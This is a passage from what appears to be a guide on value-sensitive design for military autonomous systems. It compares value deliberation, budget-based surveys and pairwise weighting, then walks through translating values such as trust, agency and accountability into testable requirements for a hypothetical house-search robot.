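|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon 1 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 7.0 |
| Weapon 2 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 6.5 |

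Weapon 1 has the highest total, even if the team's lawyers have concluded that nobody could lawfully use a weapon in a town if it scores below 6 in the first column. Giving that column more weight would reverse this result, but the same problem could arise with another pair of weapons. If the team instead sets 6 as a limit, it drops Weapon 1 before adding up any scores. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, describes a similar approach called satisficing, in which designers set a minimum for each value and look for a design that meets them all.

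Some legal rules don't work as minimum scores. Proportionality, for example, depends on the facts of each attack, so workshop participants can't settle it in advance.

Part of a value can also be a fixed limit while the rest is open to trade-offs. The Australian Department of Defence requires an identifiable official to be accountable for what an AI-enabled function does, and does not allow that accountability to pass to the technology. A team can't trade this accountability for a faster machine, but it can still discuss whether the house-search robot should record all the time or only when it enters a room.

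The opposite danger is that participants call everything they care about non-negotiable, until no design passes. For each proposed limit, the team should ask who imposes it and what would breach it. Limits set by law or ministry policy bind the project. A participant's personal conviction may be a good reason to avoid a feature, but it isn't binding.

### What people are disagreeing about

Before ranking what remains, a team should check what kind of conflict it faces. Van de Poel separates conflicts between two values from conflicts between people. For example, a lighter car uses less fuel but has less room for safety equipment, so the two values conflict even if everyone agrees on how important each one is. People can also disagree about whether a value is relevant, how important it is, what it means, or what it requires of a particular design.

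Ranking values mainly helps when people disagree about how important each value is, and less when they disagree about what a value means. For example, a medic and an intelligence specialist might both rank privacy first, but the medic means that the robot should not film people in bed, while the specialist means that nobody outside the unit should see the footage. Each would reject a robot designed around the other's definition, even though their rankings match.

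### Deliberating about values

Value deliberation is a structured discussion in which a group compares several solutions and talks about the values behind them. Pigmans (2019), in *Group proximity and mutual understanding*, describes how it works:

1. The group lists realistic solutions to the problem.
2. It writes down arguments for and against each one, so that everybody understands them.
3. Each person ranks the solutions in secret.
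4. The participants name the values that they think are relevant to each solution.
5. The group discusses those values. The facilitator asks who wrote each one down, why, and whether everyone agrees that it is relevant.
6. Each person ranks the solutions again.
7. The group compares the two rankings.
8. The participants say how the process affected them.

Participants rank solutions rather than values. This is an advantage because they only have to decide whether a robot that waits is better than one that doesn't. Whether privacy is more important than speed in general is close to unanswerable.

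The Delft Design for Values Institute, which publishes a toolkit for the method, recommends groups of at most ten people, a neutral facilitator, and participants who treat one another as equals. Getting participants to treat one another as equals is hard in an army, but having them rank the values in secret helps.

The best evidence of the method's effects comes from a citizens' summit in Rotterdam in July 2017, where residents discussed topics such as radicalisation and life in their neighbourhoods. Pigmans had complete data from 61 groups of three to nine people. Average agreement within groups was 0.61 before the discussion of values and 0.63 after it, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 1 means that everyone in a group gave the same ranking. Of the 380 people who completed a survey afterwards, 72% said they understood other people's views better.

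A military team should therefore expect deliberation to explain disagreements more often than it ends them. The explanation is still useful. If the medic learns that the specialist wants to film bedrooms in case there is a second bomb, the two can look for another way to find bombs.

### Two expert panels on an armed drone

Verdiesen and Dignum (2022), in *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment*, applied the method to a weapon. In their scenario, soldiers are clearing a road of improvised bombs while an autonomous drone armed with missiles protects them. The drone detects movement behind a large rock, 300 metres from the soldiers. Participants compared six options:

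| Option | What the drone recognises | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| A | Weapons aimed at the soldiers | Warns the soldiers and does nothing else |
| B | Weapons aimed at the soldiers | Asks for permission to attack |
| C | Weapons aimed at the soldiers | Attacks automatically |
| D | Weapons, and the faces of three members of an opposing group, with 99% confidence | Attacks automatically |
| E | The same as D | Tells the commander who they are and asks for permission to attack |
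| F | – | None of the other options is acceptable |

The researchers invited 33 experts, and 14 took part in two online panels. The participants included military personnel, researchers, policymakers, and people from industry and a non-governmental organisation. Two filled in a questionnaire at the wrong time, leaving 12 usable results. Participants ranked the options before the online session and again after discussing the values.

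From most to least acceptable, the first combined ranking was A, B, E, C, D, F. The second was A, B, E, D, C, F. The only change was that the automatic attack with facial recognition (D) moved ahead of the one without it (C).

Verdiesen and Dignum take the swap as a sign that talking about values changes what people find acceptable. They suggest that people may not notice the change, since most participants said they had not changed their order or had not meant to. This evidence is weak because, with 12 participants, one or two people changing their minds can swap neighbouring options with close totals, and nobody ranked the options twice without a discussion in between. One participant said the discussion had changed how she read the options, which is a smaller effect than a change in values.

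The part of the ranking that stayed the same is more informative than the part that changed. In both rounds, the three options that left the decision to attack with a person ranked above the two automatic ones. Option B also ranked above option E both times, although E gives the commander more information, so more identification did not make a request for permission more acceptable to this group.

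The discussion suggests some reasons. One participant was very uncomfortable with the recognition software and raised privacy concerns. A computer vision expert thought 99% confidence was too uncertain and that the addition made the system harder to understand. Military participants without that expertise thought the same figure made the drone more reliable. Showing "99%" on a soldier's screen might therefore raise the soldier's trust in the drone without giving any better grounds for it.

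Trust came up again in the evaluation. One participant argued that AI can make fewer errors than people, but the group found the warning-only drone the most acceptable and the most trusted. A military participant wanted people to understand the strategy and context of a mission before deciding which technology to use. Verdiesen and Dignum conclude that context affects how much weight people give to each value. This is likely, but they tested only one scenario.

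They had also given participants a list of 16 values. Participants picked eight as relevant, including safety, meaningful human control, accountability and predictability. When asked what was missing, they named values including distinction, necessity and precaution, which are all principles of the law of armed conflict. A lawyer could have spotted this gap beforehand, and a team that separates limits from values at the start is less likely to miss such principles.

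### How the list of options can decide the result

In the original process, the group writes the options. Verdiesen and Dignum wrote them themselves, and they acknowledge that participants therefore couldn't add any. Nobody could propose, for example, that the drone warn the soldiers and attack only if someone fired at them. This is a serious limitation because the list of options can determine which one wins.

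A Borda count combined the panels' rankings by giving each option points according to its place in each person's ranking. In an example with invented votes, five operators compare three versions of the house-search robot. Version A waits at the bedroom door until someone answers, version B goes in after 30 seconds, and version C goes in at once. A first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0.

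| | A (waits) | B (30 seconds) | C (at once) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three operators rank A over B over C | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Two operators rank B over C over A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 2 |

B wins with 7 points, against 6 for A and 2 for C. If C, which nobody put first, is removed, three operators still prefer A to B and two still prefer B to A. With 1 point for a first place, A now wins by 3 to 2, although no operator has changed their mind. C had helped B because the two operators who like speed put C between B and A, which widened B's lead over A on their ballots.

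A manufacturer that wanted to sell version B could exploit this by adding an extreme version C to the list. The same distortion can also happen by accident. If a lawyer decides after the vote that version C is unlawful, it would be a mistake to cross it out and declare B the winner, since B won only because C was on the list. Teams should apply the legal limits before anyone votes.

The voting rule can also change which option wins. Pigmans gives an example with 21 voters, of whom eight rank A over B over C, seven rank B over C over A, and six rank C over B over A. If only first choices count, A wins with eight votes, although the other 13 voters all put A last. A Borda count of the same rankings gives B 28 points, C 19 and A 16. Partly for this reason, Pigmans used the Borda count to compare rankings before and after a discussion, not to pick a winner.

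That is a sensible use for military teams as well. If a team does want to pick a winner, it should let participants add options. It should also recalculate the result with each option left out in turn, and report how many people prefer each option to each of the others. If the winner changes, the disagreement needs more discussion, and the team shouldn't present the result as the operators' choice.

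### Choosing features within a budget

A participatory value evaluation shows what people would give up, which a ranking doesn't. People choose from a menu of priced features within a fixed budget, then explain their choices in writing. Researchers in the Netherlands developed the method to consult citizens on government policy, including flood protection and COVID-19 measures.

Boshuijzen-van Burken, Spruit and colleagues (2023), in *Value Sensitive Design Meets Participatory Value Evaluation for Autonomous Systems in Defence*, prepared a list of options for military machines. They conducted seven interviews and then held a group decision room, which is an anonymous discussion held by computer. Seventeen people, including engineers, lawyers, ethicists and former military personnel, took part for two hours. They named themselves after fruits or animals and typed their ideas on a shared virtual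 whiteboard, so that nobody could defer to a senior colleague.

The group named 51 values. For particular machines, participants then marked where values clashed and sorted the values into "must have" and "nice to have". For a drone that drops bombs, they saw a clear tension between keeping a person in the loop and responding quickly. After considering several technical solutions, they concluded that the main cause was their distrust of autonomous systems rather than a technical impossibility. If they were right, better evidence of the drone's reliability might ease the tension more than a faster radio link would. But someone who has good reason to distrust the drone should not have to give up the approval step just because it is slow.

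In *Autonomous military systems beyond human control*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues (2024) gave two design tasks to 1,980 Australians selected to resemble the population in age, gender and education. Participants had a budget that covered at most about a quarter of what was on offer.

The first task was a submarine that clears mines. By default, it detonates a mine on its own when it is at least 99% certain that it has found one. Participants could move sliders to buy more human control, better sensors, more batteries or more Australian-made parts. On human control, they chose as follows:

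- 31% left the submarine fully autonomous;
- 61% had it ask for permission when it was less than 99% certain;
- 6% had it always ask for permission;
- 1% also wanted a person to monitor it every hour.

The second task was a drone that drops bombs and hits the intended target in 98% of cases. Here participants either bought a feature or didn't:

| Feature | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Video recordings of bombings | 40% |
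| Emergency communication system | 39% |
| Extra battery power | 32% |
| Human-assisted decision making | 28% |
| Geographical restriction | 26% |
| Attachment for spreading seeds | 18% |
| Ability to fly in a swarm | 10% |

About two-thirds of the Australian participants chose some human control over a minesweeping submarine, while 28% chose it for a bomber drone. Yet their written reasons suggest that they cared more about human control of the drone. Many wanted a person involved because the drone carries bombs over places where people live, and thought that a mistake deep underwater mattered less. Of those who left the submarine fully autonomous, 23% chose human-assisted decisions for the drone. The difference in the totals may come from the format, since the submarine task had a slider that let people choose a little control, while the drone task offered all or nothing. Boshuijzen-van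 Burken and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks differed in too many ways to isolate the cause.

The survey shows that opinions on human control vary more than a yes-or-no question would suggest. When asked directly, 33% did not support autonomous systems that can detect and strike a target, but most of these people (25% of the sample) would accept such systems if they outperformed humans at it. In the drone task, a statistical analysis sorted participants into three groups. Nobody in the largest group (58%) bought human-assisted decisions, while almost everyone in the smallest (19%) did, so an average of the two would not represent either group.

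### What a price does to the answer

The 28% figure also depends on what human-assisted decisions cost. The researchers consulted experts to make the prices realistic, but a different price could have produced a different share. To see why, take an illustration with invented prices. Operators have a budget of 10 for the house-search robot and can choose from four features:

| Feature | Cost |
|---|---|
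| Approval step before the robot enters a bedroom | 6 |
| Display of the robot's position | 4 |
| Extra training with the robot | 5 |
| Event recorder | 3 |

No three features fit, because any three add up to at least 12. An operator who most wants the display and the recorder uses 7 and has 3 left, which isn't enough for the approval step. In the results, this person appears to have rejected human approval.

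If engineers can provide the approval step for 3, the same operator can buy all three features for exactly 10. The share of people choosing approval then rises, although nobody values it more. A team should therefore run the exercise at several prices and read the written reasons before it treats a low share as a lack of interest.

Money may also be the wrong unit for the budget. An approval step might be cheap to program but still take up much of a soldier's attention. For a machine that works beside people on foot, a budget in seconds of attention per hour, based on measurements from an exercise, would be more realistic.

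Finally, legal limits should not be optional. Geographical restriction was an optional extra for the Australian drone. If a weapon can operate lawfully only inside a restricted area, the restriction belongs in the default design, and participants should spend their budget on other features.

### Comparing values in pairs

The analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, gives each value a numerical weight. Participants compare two values at a time and say how many times more important one is than the other, usually on a scale from 1 to 9. If an operator says that reliability is three times as important as speed, and speed twice as important as silence, then reliability should be six times as important as silence. The weights are in the ratio 6 to 2 to 1, or about 67%, 22% and 11%. If the operator also says that silence is more important than reliability,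 the three answers contradict each other. The method includes a check for such inconsistencies, which would not show up in a simple ranking.

Comparing values in pairs is practical only after a team has cut its list to a handful, because the number of comparisons grows quickly. Five values need 10 comparisons, 13 need 78, and the 51 values from the group decision room would need 1,275.

The weights can also look more precise than they are. A statement like "reliability is three times as important as speed" is hard to interpret without knowing how much of each is at stake. An operator might accept one more failure in a thousand missions to save ten minutes, but refuse one more failure in ten missions for the same saving. The budget exercise avoids this problem because people choose between specific amounts. Since the weights feed into a total score, the team has to remove unlawful designs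 before scoring the rest.

Pairwise comparison works best for choosing among a few lawful designs whose differences the team has already measured. The results should show each person's weights separately, because an average can hide disagreement here too.

### Redesigning the machine so that the conflict disappears

Every method so far treats the conflict as fixed. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *Values Never Conflict, Only Practices Do* reports the more optimistic view that conflicts arise from the practices in which people pursue their values, so designers can often keep both values by changing the practice or the technology. *Safe by Design Regulation for Academic Experimentation and Value Conflicts* makes the narrower point that engineering can resolve a conflict if the values clash only because of current technical limits.

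For the house-search robot, the conflict between privacy and finding casualties comes partly from the camera. Soldiers need to know whether someone is in the room, whether that person is breathing and whether there is a bomb, but they don't need to see a face. The robot could process the picture on board and send only a rough outline and a breathing rate. Van de Poel also describes respecification, which means looking for another adequate way to spell out the same value. For example, a team might replace a rule against filming in bedrooms with a rule that the robot deletes its footage after the search unless it has found a casualty or a weapon.

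Such solutions can create new conflicts. Showing a soldier only an outline improves privacy, but the soldier can't check whether the robot has mistaken a pile of blankets for a person, and so has less reason to trust its report. The team then has to consult operators again about the new design.

Values do sometimes conflict. If two casualties lie in different houses and there is only one robot, searching the first house more carefully delays help in the second. Better sensors shorten the delay but don't remove it. Redesign is still worth trying before ranking, because operators don't need to rank two values if they can have both. Moving some decisions into mission planning can also make ranking unnecessary.

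### Who decides when operators and citizens differ

Little direct evidence exists on how far operators and citizens disagree about these trade-offs. Serving members of the Australian Defence Force did not take part in the group decision room because including them would have complicated ethics approval and delayed the project beyond its funding. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the lack of participants from outside Australia. The larger survey sampled the general public and did not report operators' answers separately. A useful next study would present soldiers and citizens with the same options and the same trade-offs.

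Sometimes the two groups can agree on a feature for different reasons, which van de Poel, using the philosopher John Rawls's term, calls an overlapping consensus. In the Australian survey, the researchers had included video recordings to serve accountability. Some participants wanted them as evidence of possible war crimes, others to settle disputes about what the drone had hit, and others to improve the drone. An engineer can install the recorder without resolving these differences, but someone will later have to decide who may watch the recordings.

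When stakeholders can't agree, they can negotiate, but van de Poel warns that a compromise may reflect the views of the most powerful participants, who in a defence project are likely to be the ministry and the manufacturer. The group decision room study selected stakeholders with a method that gives affected people priority over those who are merely involved, such as politicians and industry. This helps limit a manufacturer's influence, but it doesn't settle a dispute between soldiers and civilians, because both are affected and may die if the design is wrong.

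It makes more sense to let different groups settle different questions. Operators should have the most say on what the work allows, such as how many requests a person can answer under fire. But neither operators nor citizens who will never be near the machine should decide alone how to weigh soldiers' safety against civilians', since each group would be deciding how much danger other people must accept. In a democracy, the elected government should make that choice, within the law and after hearing both groups.

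A named official should then sign the decision. Under the Australian Department of Defence's policy, the accountable official changes as a system moves from purchase into service, and the department must document each handover. Parliamentary committees can also hold inquiries, but they can examine a trade-off only if someone wrote it down. The record should therefore include the options, the rankings, the objections and the reason for the choice.

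People who live where the machine will operate have no vote in that government. Value-sensitive design can give their objections some weight by treating a feature that some stakeholders strongly oppose as a "value dam", which designers should avoid. A feature that nearly everyone wants is a "value flow", which designers should usually include. If former residents or aid workers strongly oppose a feature, the official should have to drop it or explain in writing why it is necessary. They should not have an absolute veto, because one group could then block a feature that another group needs to survive.

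Suppose operators want the robot at the bedroom door to go in after 30 seconds because, they say, a soldier under fire often can't reply in time. A panel of citizens wants it to wait for an answer because they fear armed men will follow it in. The ministry could make waiting the default and let a commander set a time limit before a mission when there is good reason to expect casualties inside. The official who signed the design would be responsible for the default, and the commander for the exception.

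## Turning values into requirements that can be checked

The ministry's decision about the bedroom door is almost specific enough for an engineer to build from, but most values are much less specific. An engineer can't build "protect privacy" or "make sure soldiers can trust the robot", and a tester can't check whether a machine meets either one. Someone has to write out, step by step, what each value requires of the machine, and any step can change what the soldiers meant.

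Few published examples show how to turn values into requirements that can be checked. Boshuijzen-van Burken found that the literature on value-sensitive design comes mostly from academics, who report the conceptual and empirical work but not the technical step.

### Values, norms and requirements

Van de Poel proposes a values hierarchy with three levels: values, norms and design requirements. In architecture, for example, beauty is a value. A norm might be that a building follows the rules of classicism, and a requirement might fix the proportions of its columns.

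Before writing a norm, the team has to decide what the value means. Van de Poel describes three ways to understand the privacy of information, and each would produce a different house-search robot:

- If privacy means secrecy, the robot should collect as little as possible and delete it soon.
- If privacy means control over one's own information, residents should consent to the recording, which an unconscious casualty can't do.
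- If privacy means that information goes only where people would find it fitting, a heat image may go to the medic but not into an intelligence file.

The last meaning probably suits a rescue best, because the robot can look for casualties without making every image available to everyone. The team would still have to specify what happens when one image shows both a casualty and a rifle.

A norm should be both an appropriate and a sufficient response to the value. "Soldiers share images of residents only with the rescue team" is appropriate, but insufficient if the robot stores every image on a drive that an enemy could capture. A requirement is more specific than a norm about when it applies and what has to happen. For example, the norm that the robot deletes its footage after a search becomes a requirement once it sets a ten-minute limit and requires a soldier to mark any images worth keeping.

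Two competent teams can start from the same value and build different things, because none of these steps is a logical deduction. Boshuijzen-van Burken gives the example of safety catches. On an M16 rifle, the shooter has to move a lever from "safe" before firing. Glock pistols have the safety in the trigger, so it releases as the shooter pulls. Both designs prevent accidental shots, but the trigger version removes the delay of moving a lever, which may make the weapon less safe for the person in front of it. Designers who start from "safety" still have to decide whose safety to put first.

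A team can also work upwards, by asking what each requirement is for. Suppose a draft specification requires the robot to record how quickly each soldier answers its requests. If the purpose is to understand accidents, the record should also show what else the soldier was dealing with at the time. If the purpose is to rank soldiers by speed, the requirement discourages careful thought and the team should probably drop it. Van de Poel points out that asking this question can uncover values nobody had stated.

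### How IEEE 7000 records the steps

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published IEEE 7000-2021, a standard for this kind of work, in September 2021. Two other standards organisations adopted it the next year as ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022). The standard has four main processes: describing how and where people will use the system, eliciting and prioritising values, defining ethical requirements, and designing to reduce the risk that the system fails to meet them. A fifth process covers what the organisation using the standard tells others about the work.

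*Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) illustrates the method with an app that tracks the location of elderly customers in a clothes shop. Students who visited the shop and talked to customers learned that helpfulness was the most important value the app could offer. In the standard's terms, helpfulness is a core value, and quick access to sales staff is a value quality, meaning one of the ways helpfulness shows itself in this shop. The app might provide that access through a large green button that calls an assistant.

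The ethical value requirement comes between the value quality and the button. It can be technical or organisational, and it should be precise, preferably with a testable threshold. The shop's app needs both kinds, because the button is useless unless the shop hires enough staff to answer the calls. A soldier's "stop" button is also useless if nobody has time to watch the robot.

The team then identifies what could prevent each requirement from being met. The standard calls these threats, and the team designs a control for each one. If a failure could do serious harm, the team also estimates how likely each threat is and how much damage it could do, and documents the risk that remains. The Value Register links values, requirements, threats and controls by number, so an auditor can trace any of them back to its origin.

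This usefully extends van de Poel's hierarchy with a place for requirements on the organisation and a routine for asking how a requirement could fail. The vocabulary is harder to use, because specialists place the same term on different levels. Spiekermann and Winkler write that the standard calls a value quality a "demonstrator", while Hofstetter and Verbovszky, in *How AI Learns the Bundeswehr's "Innere Führung"*, use that word for the features built into the system. A project should therefore define its terms on the first page of its register.

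The evidence for the standard comes mostly from people who helped write it, including Spiekermann, who was vice-chair of the working group. In three case studies, stakeholders identified an average of 16 to 19 values each, and the technical head of a UNICEF platform estimated that the method changes 80% to 85% of how one designs a system. These results suggest that teams find more values and change their designs, but not that the finished systems serve those values better. The IEEE warns that its standards do not guarantee safety.

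### Defence projects that have tried it

The fullest military example is GhostPlay, a project on AI for fast defence decisions. The German armed forces' research centre funded it, and Hofstetter was its value lead, the person who guides the ethical work under the standard. In 2022, ten officers were interviewed for the project about how AI would fit with *Innere Führung*, the German military's code of leadership, under which soldiers remain citizens with their own conscience.

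Hofstetter and Verbovszky then work through an imagined case, an uncrewed version of the Gepard anti-aircraft tank. They start from the core value of human dignity. One of its value qualities is that a person authorises fire. To make this possible, the software could display the probability that the target is a legitimate enemy (98.9% in the example), count down the seconds during which firing would still be useful, and offer a button that hands the engagement to the machine. One threat is that the software miscalculates the countdown, and a control is to test the calculation on data the developers did not use to build it.

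They conclude that this makes the ethics of an AI measurable, but the test only measures the accuracy of a countdown. An accurate countdown might still give the officer two seconds, too little time to consider anyone's dignity. The requirement describes how long the weapon can usefully fire, while the value depends on how long a person needs to decide. A better requirement would set a minimum decision time, based on trials with officers, and have the machine hold its fire whenever less time remains.

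The other military example is a panel on responsible technology for the Future Combat Air System, a French, German and Spanish programme. The panel had a workshop on IEEE 7000 in February 2021 (Grohs and Koch, 2023, *Ethics by Design fuer FCAS*). In March 2023 it heard reasons why the standard might not fully apply to the programme, but the minutes do not list them (FCAS Forum, 2023, *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting*). According to slides from that meeting, organisations that follow the method should avoid outside services that they can't access or control (Koch, 2023, *Value-Based Engineering und Standardisierung von KI im Bereich Verteidigung*). This is one likely obstacle, because hardly any company in a secret aircraft programme with suppliers in three countries would have access to everything.

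No published account appears to describe applying the standard to a real military system all the way from the first interviews to tested requirements. A numbered register is still worth adopting, since a small team can keep one in a spreadsheet.

### The requirements from the Dutch soldiers

After the virtual mission and workshop, Van Diggelen and colleagues wrote requirements for their next design without using the standard. Some follow closely from what the soldiers said, and others depend heavily on the researchers' judgement.

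| What the soldiers said | Requirement | The researchers' own contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Control shouldn't add to their workload | Limit the communication load | Small: they also suggested making more decisions before the mission |
| They felt less in control when they didn't know what an unseen robot was doing, and couldn't tell whether a robot in view was hostile | Support awareness of the robot's location and activities | Small for the unseen robot, but the problem of hostile robots gets no requirement of its own |
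| The robot can't arrest anyone, and an enemy who sees it knows that soldiers are coming | Keep the robot near people | Large |
| On a covert mission, the robot has to move silently | Keep the robot out of missions that need silence | Large |
| Missions seldom go to plan | Let the robot determine the timing and execution of pre-planned instructions | Large |

Keeping the robot near people would help if someone in the house needs arresting. It doesn't address the other concern in the remark, and might make it worse, because an enemy who spots the robot would then know almost exactly where the soldiers are. It also conflicts with sending the robot into a house ahead of the soldiers. A checkable requirement might be that at least two soldiers can reach the robot within 30 seconds, which would leave it some freedom to go first.

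The requirement about silence originally called for a quiet robot, but the researchers doubted that a robot could be quiet, so they changed it to limit the robot's use. That decision is reasonable, but one of the two teams in their scenario gathers intelligence covertly with five robots, and on a strict reading it would lose all of them. The record should keep the original reason for the restriction, preferably with a noise limit, so that the ministry can lift it when a quieter robot passes a test.

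The soldiers' remark about plans supports some flexibility but doesn't specify how much. The researchers allowed only what-if instructions that people write beforehand. A team that gave more weight to the soldiers' wish for "professional discretion" could have written a looser requirement from the same remark.

None of the five requirements includes a number yet, so a tester couldn't fail a robot on any of them. They also don't cover training or accountability, although the soldiers named both as values. That may be because the robot was still at a very early stage of design, but these values are easy to leave out because much of the work they require falls to the organisation rather than the engineers.

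### Translating the five values

The table below gives one possible translation of each value for the house-search robot. The numbers are illustrative, and a real team would need several norms for each value.

| Value | Norm | Requirement on the machine | Requirement on people or the organisation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Soldiers rely on the robot's reports only in conditions where the reports are reliable | It reports "can't tell" when smoke or darkness exceeds the level at which engineers tested it | The unit tells soldiers the robot's error rate in each condition | Give soldiers reports from good and bad conditions and count how often they check the room themselves |
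| Knowledge | The robot notices people who may need help, and soldiers know what it is doing and what it can miss | It detects at least 95 of 100 people lying on a floor, and displays its position and task | The briefing covers its blind spots, including those caused by its low camera | Hide dummies in a house, and question soldiers during a pause in the exercise |
| Agency | The robot chooses how to carry out an order within set limits, and the operator can refuse what it proposes | It stops within one second of a command, and takes no listed moral decision if nobody answers | Orders allow soldiers to refuse its advice, and the squad has enough people to check it | Have it give wrong advice during an exercise and count how many soldiers overrule it |
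| Training | Nobody directs the robot on a mission without having shown that they can | It has a practice mode in which an instructor can switch on real faults | Commanders assign only soldiers who have passed | Cut the radio link without warning and see whether the soldier notices and responds correctly |
| Accountability | Each moral decision has a named person with the authority to make it | It records limits, orders, answers and what the soldier's screen showed | The mission order names who may change each limit | Ask an outside investigator to work out from the record who decided what, and on what information |

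The aim of a trust requirement is calibrated trust, which, as Fitzgerald and colleagues point out, includes recognising when a machine is reaching its limits. The usual mistake is to require more trust. If a contract requires soldiers to rate their trust in the robot at five out of seven or higher, the manufacturer can meet that requirement simply by giving the robot a confident voice.

Suppose the robot's report that a room is empty is right 98% of the time in clear air but only 70% of the time in smoke. In a test, each soldier gets 20 reports from each condition. One soldier accepts 19 reports from clear air and 5 from smoke. Another accepts 12 of each. Both accept 24 of 40 reports, so they might get the same overall trust score, but only the first relies on the robot sensibly. The second wastes time searching rooms with clear air again and may leave casualties behind in smoky ones.

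For knowledge, the robot's perception of the scene needs its own requirement and test, because designers are likely to improve only the soldier's screen. A detection rate of 95% can hide a serious gap if every dummy in the test represents an uncovered adult. The dummies should also represent children, people under blankets, and casualties whose skin has cooled. Boshuijzen-van Burken describes a similar failure in the video-call software Zoom. Its virtual backgrounds could help people hide signs of their social background, but the contrast threshold made some darker-skinned users partly disappear.

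Agency covers both the robot's discretion and the operator's power. The specification has to list what the robot may decide alone. If the robot's route could determine which of two casualties gets help first, one solution is to let the robot choose its route but require it to report any unsearched rooms whenever it finds a casualty. The medic can then decide whether to treat that person or send the robot to search the remaining rooms.

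Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations at the University of Southern Denmark, gives the most useful account of the operator's side. In remarks to a United Nations meeting in Geneva, Bode (2026) defined human agency as "the intentional capacity to take actions and affect outcomes". An earlier policy brief, *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025), argues that agency is distributed between people and machines when they work together. How much agency a person has depends on the whole situation, so an engineer can't determine it from a list of the controls.

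A button to refuse the robot's proposal to skip a house gives a soldier very little agency if the soldier has three seconds, no other information about the house, and a sergeant who asks for a reason every time. Bode calls this nominal control, in which people seem to perform an important function but lack the time, information or mental capacity to do it. People also tend to accept a machine's output over their own judgement, more so under stress. The typical mistranslation of agency is "a human approves every action". This requirement can produce the nominal control it was meant to prevent, because a soldier who gets dozens of requests will start approving them without looking.

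Bode recommends that people be able to check a system's output against other sources, challenge it, and send concerns back to those who designed and tested the system. For the skipped house, the other source could be a neighbour who says that someone still lives there. These recommendations come from a project that worked with a range of stakeholders, and Bode acknowledges that they depend on an organisation being open to feedback. They would fail under a sergeant who punishes refusals, so the table includes a requirement on orders as well as one on the stop command.

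The German officers also wanted to decide for themselves whether to use the AI at all. An army can't easily give that choice to every soldier in a team that depends on the equipment, but it could let the commander on the spot leave the robot in the vehicle without asking permission.

A training requirement can easily end up measuring hours instead of skill, because hours are easy to count. "Every operator completes an eight-hour course" is checkable, but a soldier can complete the course and still not notice that the robot has lost its radio link. One of the German officers asked for "really good training, and very realistic training", and a test with real faults comes closer to that. If the robot learns about its human teammates, as the Dutch soldiers wanted, the specification should also limit what it can learn between tests.

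For accountability, the record should include what was on the soldier's screen. Without that, investigators couldn't tell from forty hours of video why a soldier believed that a room was empty. A common mistake is to record everything the robot does and leave this out. It is just as important to record who made each decision. The ten German officers agreed that only the military leader is responsible for using the AI, and one said that nobody could trace responsibility back to a developer who had programmed it five years earlier. That rule is clear, but it would make a commander answer for a camera that someone else approved. The record should name the person who accepted the camera's height, the commander who set the time limit at the door, and the soldier who relied on the report, so that investigators can look at each decision separately.

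Requirements from different values can also conflict. The rule that the robot deletes images of people after ten minutes protects privacy but could destroy evidence a family needs for a complaint. The team might let the robot move its footage to a sealed store that only an investigator can open. That weakens privacy somewhat, so the people who approved the original rule should approve the change.

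### One chain from remark to test

Another example, again with illustrative numbers, begins with the soldiers' complaint about robots out of sight. The team classifies the complaint under knowledge and writes the norm that the soldier should know what an unseen robot is doing. The requirement is that the soldier's display shows the robot's position, its current task and the age of the data, and that the data is at most five seconds old while the radio link holds.

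Someone should justify the five-second limit. A robot that walks at one metre per second covers five metres in that time, so in a small flat it may already be in the next room. With a two-second limit, the five robots would send 150 messages a minute instead of 60 if they all reported that often, and on a covert mission every transmission gives the enemy a chance to detect them. An extra message whenever a robot passes through a doorway would probably be better, because it would tell the soldier which room the robot is in and add few transmissions.

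Next, the team looks for threats. If the clocks in the robot and the display are ten seconds apart, old data can look new. As a control, the equipment could compare the two clocks before the mission and warn the soldier if they differ by more than one second.

An engineer can check the requirement by logging a thousand updates and measuring their age. Because this tests only the display and the norm is about the soldier, the team also runs an exercise. An instructor pauses the action without warning, blanks the screens and asks each soldier where the robot is, what it is doing, and how old that information was. Twelve soldiers with five pauses each give 60 answers to each question. Before the exercise, the team decides that at least 54 of the 60 answers to each question must be correct.

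Suppose the soldiers get 57 right on position, 55 on task and 31 on age. The display met its requirement at every pause, yet the soldiers often didn't know how old their information was. If the link failed, they might take a robot's last known position for its current one. The team could make the robot's symbol fade as the data ages, with its age in seconds beside it, and then repeat the exercise. Fresher data wouldn't solve the problem. The team should also look at the answers person by person, because one confused soldier could account for five of the errors.

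### What each step leaves out

A trace table records the whole chain in one place. The version below gives each entry a number, as IEEE 7000 does, and adds a column for what the step left out.

| Level | Entry | What it leaves out | What the team does about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remark | Soldiers felt less in control when they didn't know what an unseen robot was doing | – | Keeps the soldiers' own words |
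| Value K | Knowledge | The feeling of having less control | Links it to the stop command under agency |
| Norm K1 | The soldier knows what an unseen robot is doing | The robot's grasp of the scene, and whether a robot in view is hostile | Writes norms K2 and K3 |
| Requirement K1.1 | Position, task and age of data, at most five seconds old while the link holds | What the robot has found, and what happens when the link fails | Writes requirements K1.2 and K1.3 |
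| Test of K1 | Questions during a paused exercise | Whether soldiers can use the information under fire | Asks a named official to accept the gap or order another test |

The phrase "while the link holds" creates the biggest omission. Engineers need it because a display can't show data it doesn't receive, but it excludes one of the situations in which soldiers most need to know what the robot is doing. Requirement K1.3 might be that a robot that loses its link finishes the room it is in and returns to the last doorway where it had a signal. Soldiers briefed on this would know roughly where to look for the robot, even with a blank screen.

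The team can start from each value in the table and look for values without a requirement and requirements without a test. This check would have revealed that the Dutch list lacked requirements on training and accountability. The team can also work back from each requirement to find features that serve no named value. If an engineer changes the five seconds to fifteen to save battery power, the table also shows which test to repeat and which soldiers' complaint the change affects.

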